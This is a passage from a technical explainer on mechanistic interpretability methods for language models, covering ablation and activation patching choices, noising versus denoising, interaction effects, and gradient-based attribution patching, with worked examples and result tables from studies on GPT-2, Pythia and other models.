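u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units' outputs is positive. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which switches on u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which switches on u₂. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on none of the units. The third unit is off for all four activations.

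Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs "A", but only because u₃, a unit that no natural input activates, has switched on. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The output alone would seem to confirm that this direction carries the class. In an extended version of the network, the same patch looks safe in some contexts but changes the answer to a third class in others.

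The example also shows that averaging activations can change the network's output. The average class-A activation, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between two activations that the network classifies as "A", but all three units are off and the network doesn't output "A".

One reply to the objection is that unnatural states are unavoidable and often harmless. Li and Janson note that a network's components are so closely related that changing almost any one of them produces a combination that never normally occurs. This matters only if the difference affects later computation. In Grant and colleagues' terms, if W is the next layer's weight matrix and v is a change to the activation h with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the layer's output stays the same. A natural state can also mislead, as when an activation from another prompt makes the model answer that prompt.

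Matched prompts and optimal constants reduce the problem by making the replacement fit better with the activations around it. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in an activation to patch. The penalty is on the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

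This remedy requires someone to label the intended properties. It applies to patches that a method learns, so it doesn't directly help with zeroing a head. Its target is also an average, and in the small network the average was itself an activation that the later units failed to recognise. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts.

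### Choosing the metric

The choice of metric can change how removals rank even when the replacement stays the same. Suppose that on one prompt "Mary" has a probability of 49% and "John" has 1.4%, roughly the average figures for GPT-2 small, and that three removals change only the logits named here.

| Effect of the removal | Change in logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Change in log probability of "Mary" |
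|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the "Mary" logit by 1 | −1 | 49% to 26% | −0.63 |
| Lowers both names' logits by 2 | 0 | 49% to 12% | −1.43 |
| Raises the "John" logit by 2 | −2 | 49% to 45% | −0.09 |

The last removal ranks highest by logit difference and lowest by probability. The second removal, which could be the loss of a component that promotes names in general, lowers the probability most but leaves the logit difference unchanged.

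Probability and log probability always rank removals in the same order for a single prompt, but their averages over several prompts can rank them differently. If one removal lowers the right answer's probability from 90% to 60% on one prompt, the drop is 30 percentage points, or 0.41 in log probability. If another lowers it from 2% to 0.2% on a different prompt, the drop is only 1.8 points, but 2.3 in log probability.

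Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in a corrupted run where "Mary" had an average probability of only 3%, so no head could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. The effect of the negative name mover 11.10 fell below their detection threshold. The logit difference has no such floor, and it revealed the head. However, in a run that favours "John", a patch that merely disrupts the model and flattens its logits moves the difference towards zero, which looks like a partial recovery of "Mary". Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

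Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. Linearity matters because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a given contribution shifts the logits by a similar amount regardless of the starting probability.

### How far these choices move a result

Removal experiments often test a whole circuit at once. The analyst ablates everything outside it and calculates what percentage of the full model's logit difference remains, a score known as faithfulness. Miller and colleagues identified six choices behind such a test:

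- the units of the circuit, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace a unit's whole output, only what one later unit receives from it, or a complete path through the network
- the replacement value
- whether to intervene at all token positions or only those named in the circuit
- whether to put corrupted activations into a clean run or the reverse
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

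They examined seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. They then varied the test of the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Replacing individual connections gave substantially higher scores than replacing whole outputs. Replacing activations with random draws gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and intervening at every position gave lower scores than intervening at specific ones. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other combinations gave scores below zero.

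The order of the arithmetic also mattered, because calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing the average logit differences. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until the analyst has also specified the ablation and the metric. For example, they recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the machinery that determines that the output should be a name, and mean ablation if it shouldn't.

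Benchmarks have since dealt with this by fixing the choices. Mueller and colleagues assign each prompt in *MIB* a set of corrupted versions and use the logit difference throughout. They calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the metric, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. They repeat this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The area under the resulting curve rewards methods that find helpful components. The area between the curve and 1 measures how closely the circuits reproduce the model, including the parts that do harm.

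One test uses a model trained to solve IOI with a known circuit, so the selected connections can be checked against the right answer. This approach was inspired by the earlier benchmark InterpBench. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same evaluation, in which filtering out components with unstable contributions was particularly effective. Fixing the prompts and the form of replacement makes methods comparable, but the resulting ranking is specific to those choices.

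Zero ablation is also still used, with controls for general damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five language models and zeroed them. For comparison, they zeroed a random set with as many heads and as many MLPs as the circuit. On most tasks, zeroing the circuit reduced accuracy more, which would normally count as evidence that the circuit matters for the task.

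They then removed the circuits of other tasks. When circuits consisted of heads and whole MLPs and were found with one of their two methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With single neurons the gap was 29.4 points, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. The conclusions also held under mean ablation, so replacing activations with zero doesn't explain them. Comparing against the removal of random parts corrects for the number of parts removed, but it can't show whether the chosen parts serve one task or nearly all of them.

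Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, measured how the numbers of the letters B and C in a string changed the preference of Pythia-410M, a small language model, between two answer words. To select heads, they tested two replacements for the heads' outputs: zeros, and averages from strings with the opposite count. Zeroing tests whether the effect disappears, but it could disappear merely because zeroing disrupts the model. Using the averages tests whether the heads can also move the preference in the expected direction by the expected amount.

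The effect persisted under all eight forms of replacement tested on the selected heads, but its size varied. The least effective replacement removed 81% of the influence of the counts for one ordering of the letters, but only 52% for another.

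## Choosing the run to intervene on

An experimenter can combine runs on a clean and a corrupted prompt in two ways. Noising copies a component's corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. Denoising copies its clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns. The two methods often give different results even though they exchange the same two activations, because the rest of the model processes the clean prompt in noising and the corrupted prompt in denoising.

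Noising tests whether the component is necessary while everything else works, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient while everything else is corrupted. In this section, the noising effect is the drop in the metric (the removal effect with its sign reversed) and the denoising effect is the rise, so both are positive when the component helps.

### Necessary or sufficient

The two-part networks from earlier show how much the answers can differ. Both activations are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the experimenter patches only one of them. The third network is a plain sum, included for comparison.

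| Network | Noising one part | Denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| Either suffices: min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 0 | 1 |
| Both needed: a₁ × a₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Sum: a₁ + a₂ | 1 | 1 |

For the first two networks, the noising figures are the losses on removal found earlier. Denoising one part restores the whole output when either part suffices, but none of it when both are needed, because the other part is still 0. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two cases, as OR and AND gates, to argue that neither direction is better in general. A sweep that uses only noising misses redundant parts, and one that uses only denoising misses parts that depend on each other.

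Denoising can show that one stage of a circuit is sufficient without finding the stages before it, because a clean activation includes what earlier components contributed. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads after a name swap, the whole logit difference came back, although the earlier duplicate-token heads were still corrupted. The restored activations already contained the signal those heads supply.

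Both patterns appear in larger models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched whole layers in both directions on 71 prompt pairs. Attention in layers 21 and 24 had a much larger effect under noising than under denoising, which the paper interprets as a sign that these layers are more necessary than sufficient.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between noising and denoising to sort the connections between components. They search for a circuit once with each method, then label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) sorts connections the same way in a study of post-training.

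To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. Almost all the OR connections into a component came from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

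The sorting depends on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections will appear only on the noising list and be mistaken for AND connections. Chen and colleagues address this by keeping equal numbers of connections on both lists. This worked acceptably in their tests, but it is still an assumption about the model.

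Circuits found by noising alone are also less reproducible. A search that removes connections one at a time will discard whichever of two redundant connections it tests first and keep the other, so the result depends on the order of testing. Over 30 runs with different random seeds, circuits found by noising alone varied more than those found by using both noising and denoising.

### The interaction between a component and its bypass

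*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the difference between the two effects. The paper divides the residual stream just after a component into the component's own output and everything else that reaches that point, which it calls the component's bypass. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads.

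Let h be the component's clean output and h′ its corrupted output, and let r and r′ be the clean and corrupted values of the bypass. Φ(r, h) is the metric that results when the later layers process the sum r + h. Four runs cover all the combinations:

| Run | Bypass | Component | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Φ(r, h) |
| Noised | Clean | Corrupted | Φ(r, h′) |
| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean | Φ(r′, h) |
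| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Φ(r′, h′) |

The two effects are

noising effect = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′)

denoising effect = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction,

I = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′) − Φ(r′, h) + Φ(r′, h′),

and so

noising effect = denoising effect + I.

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on what the bypass carries. Calculating it takes only two patched runs per component, because all components share the same clean and corrupted runs.

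In the "either suffices" network, the bypass for one part is the other part, and I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the noising effect is 1 − 1 = 0. In the "both needed" network, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the noising effect is 0 + 1 = 1. In the sum network, I = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The signs are opposite to those given earlier for the same networks because the earlier interaction was calculated from losses relative to the clean run, and this one is calculated from gains relative to the corrupted run.

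We can use the same four runs to split the total difference between the clean and corrupted metrics into the denoising effect of the component, the denoising effect of the bypass, and the interaction I. Noising credits the component with all of the interaction, while denoising credits it with none. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure", following the statistical literature on causal mediation, because it travels only through the component. But it isn't a better measure of importance, since it gives each part of the "both needed" network a score of zero. The component and its bypass produce the interaction jointly, and there is no neutral way to assign it to one of them.

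### When the interaction disappears

The interaction has the same connection to curvature as the error of a gradient estimate. Each effect is again an average slope multiplied by the change in activation, h − h′. Noising takes the average with a clean bypass and denoising with a corrupted one, so the two effects differ only if the slope changes as the bypass moves from r′ to r. Since the rate of change of a slope is a second derivative,

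I = (h − h′)ᵀ H̄ (r − r′),

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. It follows that

|I| ≤ ‖h − h′‖ × ‖r − r′‖ × (largest curvature on the parallelogram).

If the later layers and the metric are affine (linear apart from a constant), the second derivatives are zero, so the interaction is zero no matter how different the prompts are. If the prompts are very similar, both distances are small and so is their product. Halving both distances divides the bound by four but only roughly halves the effects themselves, so the interaction becomes smaller relative to them.

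The measurements on GPT-2 small fit this account. For six heads with different roles, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation from its clean value toward its corrupted value. On IOI, the three circuit heads in layer 11, which have only one MLP and the final layer norm after them, each have an interaction of about 0.02 or less, while many earlier heads in the circuit have interactions above 0.3.

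### How much the two rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in several models, using exact patching rather than gradient estimates, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. In the greater-than task, the prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a correct continuation is a number above 32.

| Task | Model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
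|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Unrelated names, none repeated | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

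In the bottom rows of the table, the ranking of heads in one direction barely predicts the ranking in the other. However, these correlations cover all heads, and most heads have little effect on any one task. Reordering unimportant heads lowers the correlation as much as reordering important ones, so the effects of individual heads are more informative.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts. Symmetry could be another reason. If a test set contains every pair of prompts in both orders, and the metric always measures how strongly the output favours the clean prompt's answer, then noising a head in one pair is the same intervention as denoising it in the reversed pair, so the two effects are equal. The average noising and denoising effects over the whole set are then equal too, however nonlinear the model is. Swapping two names can produce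 a test set close to this, but substituting unrelated names can't, because the resulting sentence has no right answer. Good agreement on swapped names therefore doesn't show that the interactions on individual prompts are small.

### The heads that each direction misses

The single-head results come from 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a corrupted version that uses unrelated names. The ranking orders GPT-2 small's 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

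| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
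| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising ranks the name movers and the backups that resemble them too low. Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, because most of its contribution isn't needed when the rest of the model is intact. For head 9.6, the interaction is larger than the denoising effect, so noising makes a head that promotes "Mary" look like one of the most harmful in the model. The sweep in *MURANO* ranked the three name movers first, so not every way of replacing a head's output gives them low scores.

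According to Wang and colleagues, four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising. Only joint removals can test whether these heads take over when a name mover fails, and a negative interaction doesn't prove that they do.

Denoising ranks the early parts of the circuit too low. Noising puts all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the top 26, the number of heads in the original circuit, while denoising puts only one of them there, head 5.5. Denoising also ranks the S-inhibition heads too low, but to a lesser degree, although head 8.6, the most important of them by noising, ranks 133rd by denoising.

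These heads help the model choose between names already in the sentence. A sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy, so restoring the signal that "John" is a repeat hardly changes the logit difference. This is the "both needed" pattern, where the two parts are the signal and the names. It also explains Zhang and Nanda's full recovery, since both names are still in the prompt after a swap.

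Swapping the names only partly solves the problem. With that corruption, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the rankings nearly matched, but that noising left all four induction heads outside the top 26. An analyst therefore needs to choose the direction and the corrupted prompt together. With unrelated names, noising reveals the early heads and denoising reveals the name movers, so finding both groups of heads requires running both directions.

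The sign of the interaction alone does not identify a head's role. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, but for different reasons. An induction head helps only when the rest of the model is intact. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, has a positive interaction because it does less harm in the clean run than in the other run. A score based on a few prompts could also easily be misleading, because for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across sentences is larger than its average.

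### Why compiled models hide the problem

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from known programs, where they can check the answer. Tracr, the compiler behind many of these models, stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one component therefore usually changes a variable that later operations don't combine with anything else the corruption changed. In those cases the effects add up, and noising and denoising give matching results.

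Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, it was zero, to within 0.00001, for every component and pair of prompts. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. The exceptions occur when an operation combines two altered values, such as when it compares two counts. A method that uses only one direction can therefore do very well on these models and still miss the name movers or the induction heads in GPT-2 small.

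### Disagreement without an interaction

If all contributions simply add up, noising and denoising give the same result, but patching and ablation can still disagree. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network that chooses between two answers according to the sign of a score,

s(x) = s₀(x) + c₁(x) + … + cₙ(x).

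Here cᵢ(x) is what component i contributes on input x, and s₀(x) is everything else. Take a donor input A with a positive score and a receiver input B with a negative one. Patching component i from A into B changes the score of B by

cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B),

while deleting the component changes it by

−cᵢ(B).

The size of a patch depends on how much the component's activation differs between the two inputs, while the size of a deletion depends only on the activation in the run being intervened on. Either can be large when the other is small.

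In Khemais's example, two or more components each contribute 1 on A and −½ on B, and the constant s₀ makes s(B) = −1. Patching any one of them adds 1½ and brings the score to ½, which flips the decision. Deleting any one adds only ½ and leaves the score at −½, so the decision doesn't change. A researcher would conclude from patching that every component controls the answer, but from ablation that no single component matters.

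This disagreement doesn't require redundancy, although Khemais attributes it to that. The same numbers work with one component and s₀ = −½, giving scores of ½ on A and −1 on B. Patching the component still flips the decision, and deleting it still doesn't. The example requires that the patch change the score three times as much as the deletion does, and that the change needed to flip the decision lie between the two.

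Khemais also treats a patch that moves the output past the donor's own value as a sign of redundancy. In the example, though, each of the n patches covers only 1/n of the distance between the scores of A and B. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain such overshooting more generally in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Copying every position of one layer from the donor run reproduces the donor's output exactly. They prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts of the copied state add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole effect only if the other parts move the output back.

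Khemais presents the theorem as a contrast between patching activations and editing weights. But the same paper also shows that, for a single component, deleting a direction from its output weights has exactly the same effect as deleting that direction from its activation. The two interventions disagree because patching inserts the donor's value and the weight edit inserts zero.

### How far the idealised model carries over

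The attribution model is based on the assumptions that the score is a linear function of the residual stream and that deleting one component leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. The second assumption fails in a transformer, where deleting one component changes the contributions of later ones.

Khemais tested the theory on five small four-layer transformers. They had no final normalisation, so the first assumption held exactly. In another network trained on the same task, one MLP showed the predicted disagreement between patching and ablation. Patching it flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating it left 57% of answers correct.

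Across 39 sets of ablated components in the five networks, the idealised model tended to predict the ablated network's answers worse when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 sets, the size of the interaction had seemed to separate successful predictions from failed ones cleanly, with no sets between about 7 and 10 logits. When Khemais applied that threshold to all 39 sets, nine broke it and seven fell inside the gap. Khemais withdrew the threshold and kept the weaker claim that larger interactions go with worse predictions.

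The test on a real language model gave mixed results. For each of five IOI name pairs, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) searched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for a circuit of up to six heads and MLPs. Denoising the circuit restored part or all of the difference between the two prompts' scores. Setting the same components to zero should have removed most of that difference.

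| Names | Difference restored by denoising | Difference left after zeroing | Gap between denoising and zeroing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.678 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.224 | 0.489 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.168 | 0.546 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.852 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.396 | 0.224 |

For Anna and Mike, denoising the six components restored the clean answer, but zeroing them left 76% of the difference in place. The last column shows that the two interventions had different effects for every pair, as the theorem allows. But that column compares denoising in the corrupted run with zeroing in the clean run, so both the replacement value and the state of the rest of the model differ. The disagreement could come from the contrast between donor and receiver, interactions, or both. Telling these explanations apart would require patching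 and zeroing the same components in the same run.

Khemais found direct evidence of some interaction. In three of the five circuits, Khemais zeroed a head and an MLP separately and then together, and the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7% to 33% of their combined size. The components in each pair were in different layers, and for that case the theory has an exact formula but no useful bound.

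## Estimating the effect of removal from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, or two runs for both noising and denoising. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for every neuron of a large model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Gradients give a rough prediction of the effect of patching each of them, all at once.

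Researchers first used slopes to estimate the effect of deletion when pruning networks. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky gave each unit of a network a gate and estimated the effect of closing it from the slope of the error with respect to the gate. Molchanov and colleagues (2017) used a first-order Taylor estimate to choose which feature maps to delete from image networks, and Michel and colleagues (2019) used gates to choose which attention heads to delete from transformers. Around 2022, in a project that began at Anthropic, Nanda adapted the idea to activation patching and called it attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of replacing an activation with one from a contrasting prompt instead of zero, using the slope of a metric such as the logit difference instead of the training loss.

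### Three passes for all components

To estimate the noising effect of every component on one pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
3. Run backpropagation from the metric in the clean run, which gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one and take the dot product with the gradient.

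If component i has the activation aᵢ in the clean run and a′ᵢ in the corrupted run, the estimated change in the metric is

(a′ᵢ − aᵢ) · ∇ᵢF,

where ∇ᵢF is the gradient with respect to that component's activation in the clean run. For denoising, the experimenter takes the gradient in the corrupted run and reverses the subtraction. The two estimates use the same difference between activations but different slopes, so they can disagree just as the exact effects can. In the "either suffices" network, for example, the slope is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, which correctly predicts a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1.

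One backward pass is enough because backpropagation starts at the output and calculates each layer's slopes from those in the layer after it. The slope for an early head therefore includes the responses of later components, so the product estimates the head's total effect.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four, however many components there are. Exact patching takes one forward pass per component. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times the compute of attribution patching. Nanda admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

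The estimates also add up within a layer. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum of its estimates at each token position. Adding estimates from different layers would count some influence twice, because the estimate for a head in layer 7, for example, already includes its influence through the heads of layer 8.

### Saturated attention

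Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching ranks some important components too low, one of which is the saturation of attention weights described earlier.

They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys to get the attention weights the head would have after the patch. They then multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

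Suppose a head attends to only two positions, "Mary" and "John", and its score for "Mary" is 5 higher. The attention weight on "Mary" is then sigmoid(5) = 0.993. The corrupted query reverses the scores, so the weight falls to 0.007. Suppose also that the metric rises linearly by 3 as the weight goes from 0 to 1.

| Method | Calculation | Change in the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 3 × (0.007 − 0.993) | −2.96 |
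| Plain gradient estimate | 3 × 0.0066 × (−10) | −0.20 |
| Gradient estimate with recomputed softmax | 3 × (0.007 − 0.993) | −2.96 |

The plain estimate multiplies the slope of the sigmoid at 5 (0.0066) by the full change of −10 in the score difference. The fix is exact here only because everything after the softmax is linear. In a real model, the later layers can still introduce error into the estimate.

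Keys take more work, because changing the key at one position can alter the attention weights at every later position. The fix therefore adds up the effects over all the queries that use the key. Doing this directly takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce it to the square by using the fact that when one score changes, the softmax scales the weights on all the other positions by the same factor. Correcting all the queries and keys then takes less compute than two more forward passes.

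### Cancellation between paths

The other cause is cancellation, when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly the same size. A small error in estimating either effect can then hide the total.

Let a component have an activation of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. It contributes 10a to the metric directly, and a later layer responds to it by subtracting 8a + a². The metric is

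F(a) = 10a − (8a + a²) = 2a − a².

| Path | Exact change when a goes from 1 to 0 | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −10 | −10 |
| Through the later layer | +9 | +10 |
| Total | −1 | 0 |

The gradient estimates the direct effect exactly and overstates the indirect effect by only a ninth, but the two estimates cancel, so the estimated total effect is zero. Attribution patching would therefore rank this component last.

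Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, as if the layer kept its clean output whatever changed earlier in the model. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, because the estimate is always zero when the dropped layer is the component's own.

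In a 12-layer model, dropping the layer that offsets the component leaves only the direct path, with an estimate of −10. The other 11 estimates are zero. The score is 10/11, or 0.91, and the component is no longer at the bottom of the list. The score is close to the exact size of 1 only by coincidence, since the same component in a 24-layer model would score 10/23, or 0.43. The score in the 12-layer model would also be 0.91 if the later layer cancelled the direct effect perfectly and removal did nothing. GradDrop is therefore useful for deciding which components to check, but it is a poor measure of how large their effects are.

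To test whether cancellation caused the errors, Kramár and colleagues divided a neuron's direct effect by its total effect, which gives 10 in the example above. They calculated this ratio for the three most badly underestimated neurons that GradDrop had corrected in Pythia-12B. It was 5.35 for one and 12.2 for another, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect, which supports cancellation as the cause. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

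### Finding the most important components

Kramár and colleagues tested the estimates on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were the query, key, value and output of every attention head in one set of experiments and the MLP neurons in the other, at every token position in both. The metric was the negative log probability of the clean prompt's answer.

Three tests each used a single pair of prompts. One paired an IOI sentence with a version that had a third name, another paired a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China, and the third paired two unrelated passages of ordinary text. Two other tests averaged over many pairs, one over 120 pairs of IOI sentences and the other over 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

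Kramár and colleagues assumed that a researcher would use the estimates to rank all components and then check them by exact patching, starting from the top. They counted the forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest exact effects, including the compute used for the estimates. An overestimated component adds one unnecessary check, but an underestimated one adds many more because the researcher has to work a long way down the list to reach it.

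The researchers compared attribution patching with several methods that don't use gradients, such as patching components in random order, patching random subsets, and patching blocks of components and then examining the blocks with the largest effects. Attribution patching clearly beat them all, and AtP\*, the version with both fixes, did better still. AtP\* was only somewhat less effective on the two unrelated passages, where the patch changes nearly everything about the context. When the researchers required finding only 90% of the top components instead of all of them, the results showed that AtP\* had badly underestimated only a small minority.

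Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components on the Barcelona prompt. GradDrop moved the worst-ranked neurons far up the list, but its extra backward passes used more compute than they saved when it revealed nothing new. It also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because the components affected by cancellation tend to differ from pair to pair. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair, the softmax fix alone for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs.

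This is good evidence that gradients can narrow down a search. But Kramár and colleagues did not report whether the estimates were the right size, or count the unimportant components that ranked too high. Nearly all their tests also used noising. When they tried denoising on the IOI pairs with Pythia-12B, AtP\* performed notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

### Gradient estimates against a search by removal

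*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, makes the strongest case that gradients are good enough to find a circuit. Its method, edge attribution patching, scores the connections between components. If u is the output of an earlier component and v is the input to a later one, the estimated effect of corrupting the connection is

(u′ − u) · ∇ᵥF,

where u′ is the corrupted output. The first factor depends only on the earlier component and the second only on the later one, so the same three passes provide both. All that remains is one dot product per connection. Scoring connections also makes cancellation easier to see, because the direct path and each path through a later component get their own scores.

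Edge attribution patching keeps the connections with the largest scores. Syed, Rager and Conmy compared it with ACDC, an older method that works backwards from the output, corrupting one connection at a time and permanently removing those whose corruption hardly changes the result. They tested how well each method identified the connections in circuits that researchers had already found by hand. Edge attribution patching did better on average across the tasks, even though ACDC measures the effects of real interventions.

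The same paper found that the gradient estimates were about twice the measured effects and fitted them poorly. But recovering a circuit only requires ranking its connections above the others, which an estimate can do even if it is twice too large. ACDC also has a weakness that gradient estimates don't share, because its choice between redundant connections depends on the order of testing, as in other searches that remove connections one at a time. The result therefore shows only that one low-compute ranking did better than one removal search, not that gradients give removal effects more accurately than removal does. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, which is why Kramár and colleagues compared their estimates with exact patching instead.

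### How closely the estimates match exact patching

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the error directly. For each model and task, they took the five components with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of the gradient estimates for those components, and divided by the range of the exact effects. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token. The table shows the errors as percentages.

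| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 44 | n/a |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 36 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 | n/a | 42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 7 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 20 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | n/a | n/a | 61 |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On IOI, it is between 15% and 22% for models from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, while on factual recall it is never below 42%. This may be partly because the IOI prompts are corrupted by swapping two names, while the other tasks replace a word with a random token. But the type of corruption can't explain all of the difference, because the error is lower on greater-than than on factual recall in every model tested on both. The 7% error for Gemma-2-2B on greater-than may be unreliable, because the task needs to patch two-digit numbers as single tokens and the paper notes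 that Gemma splits them.

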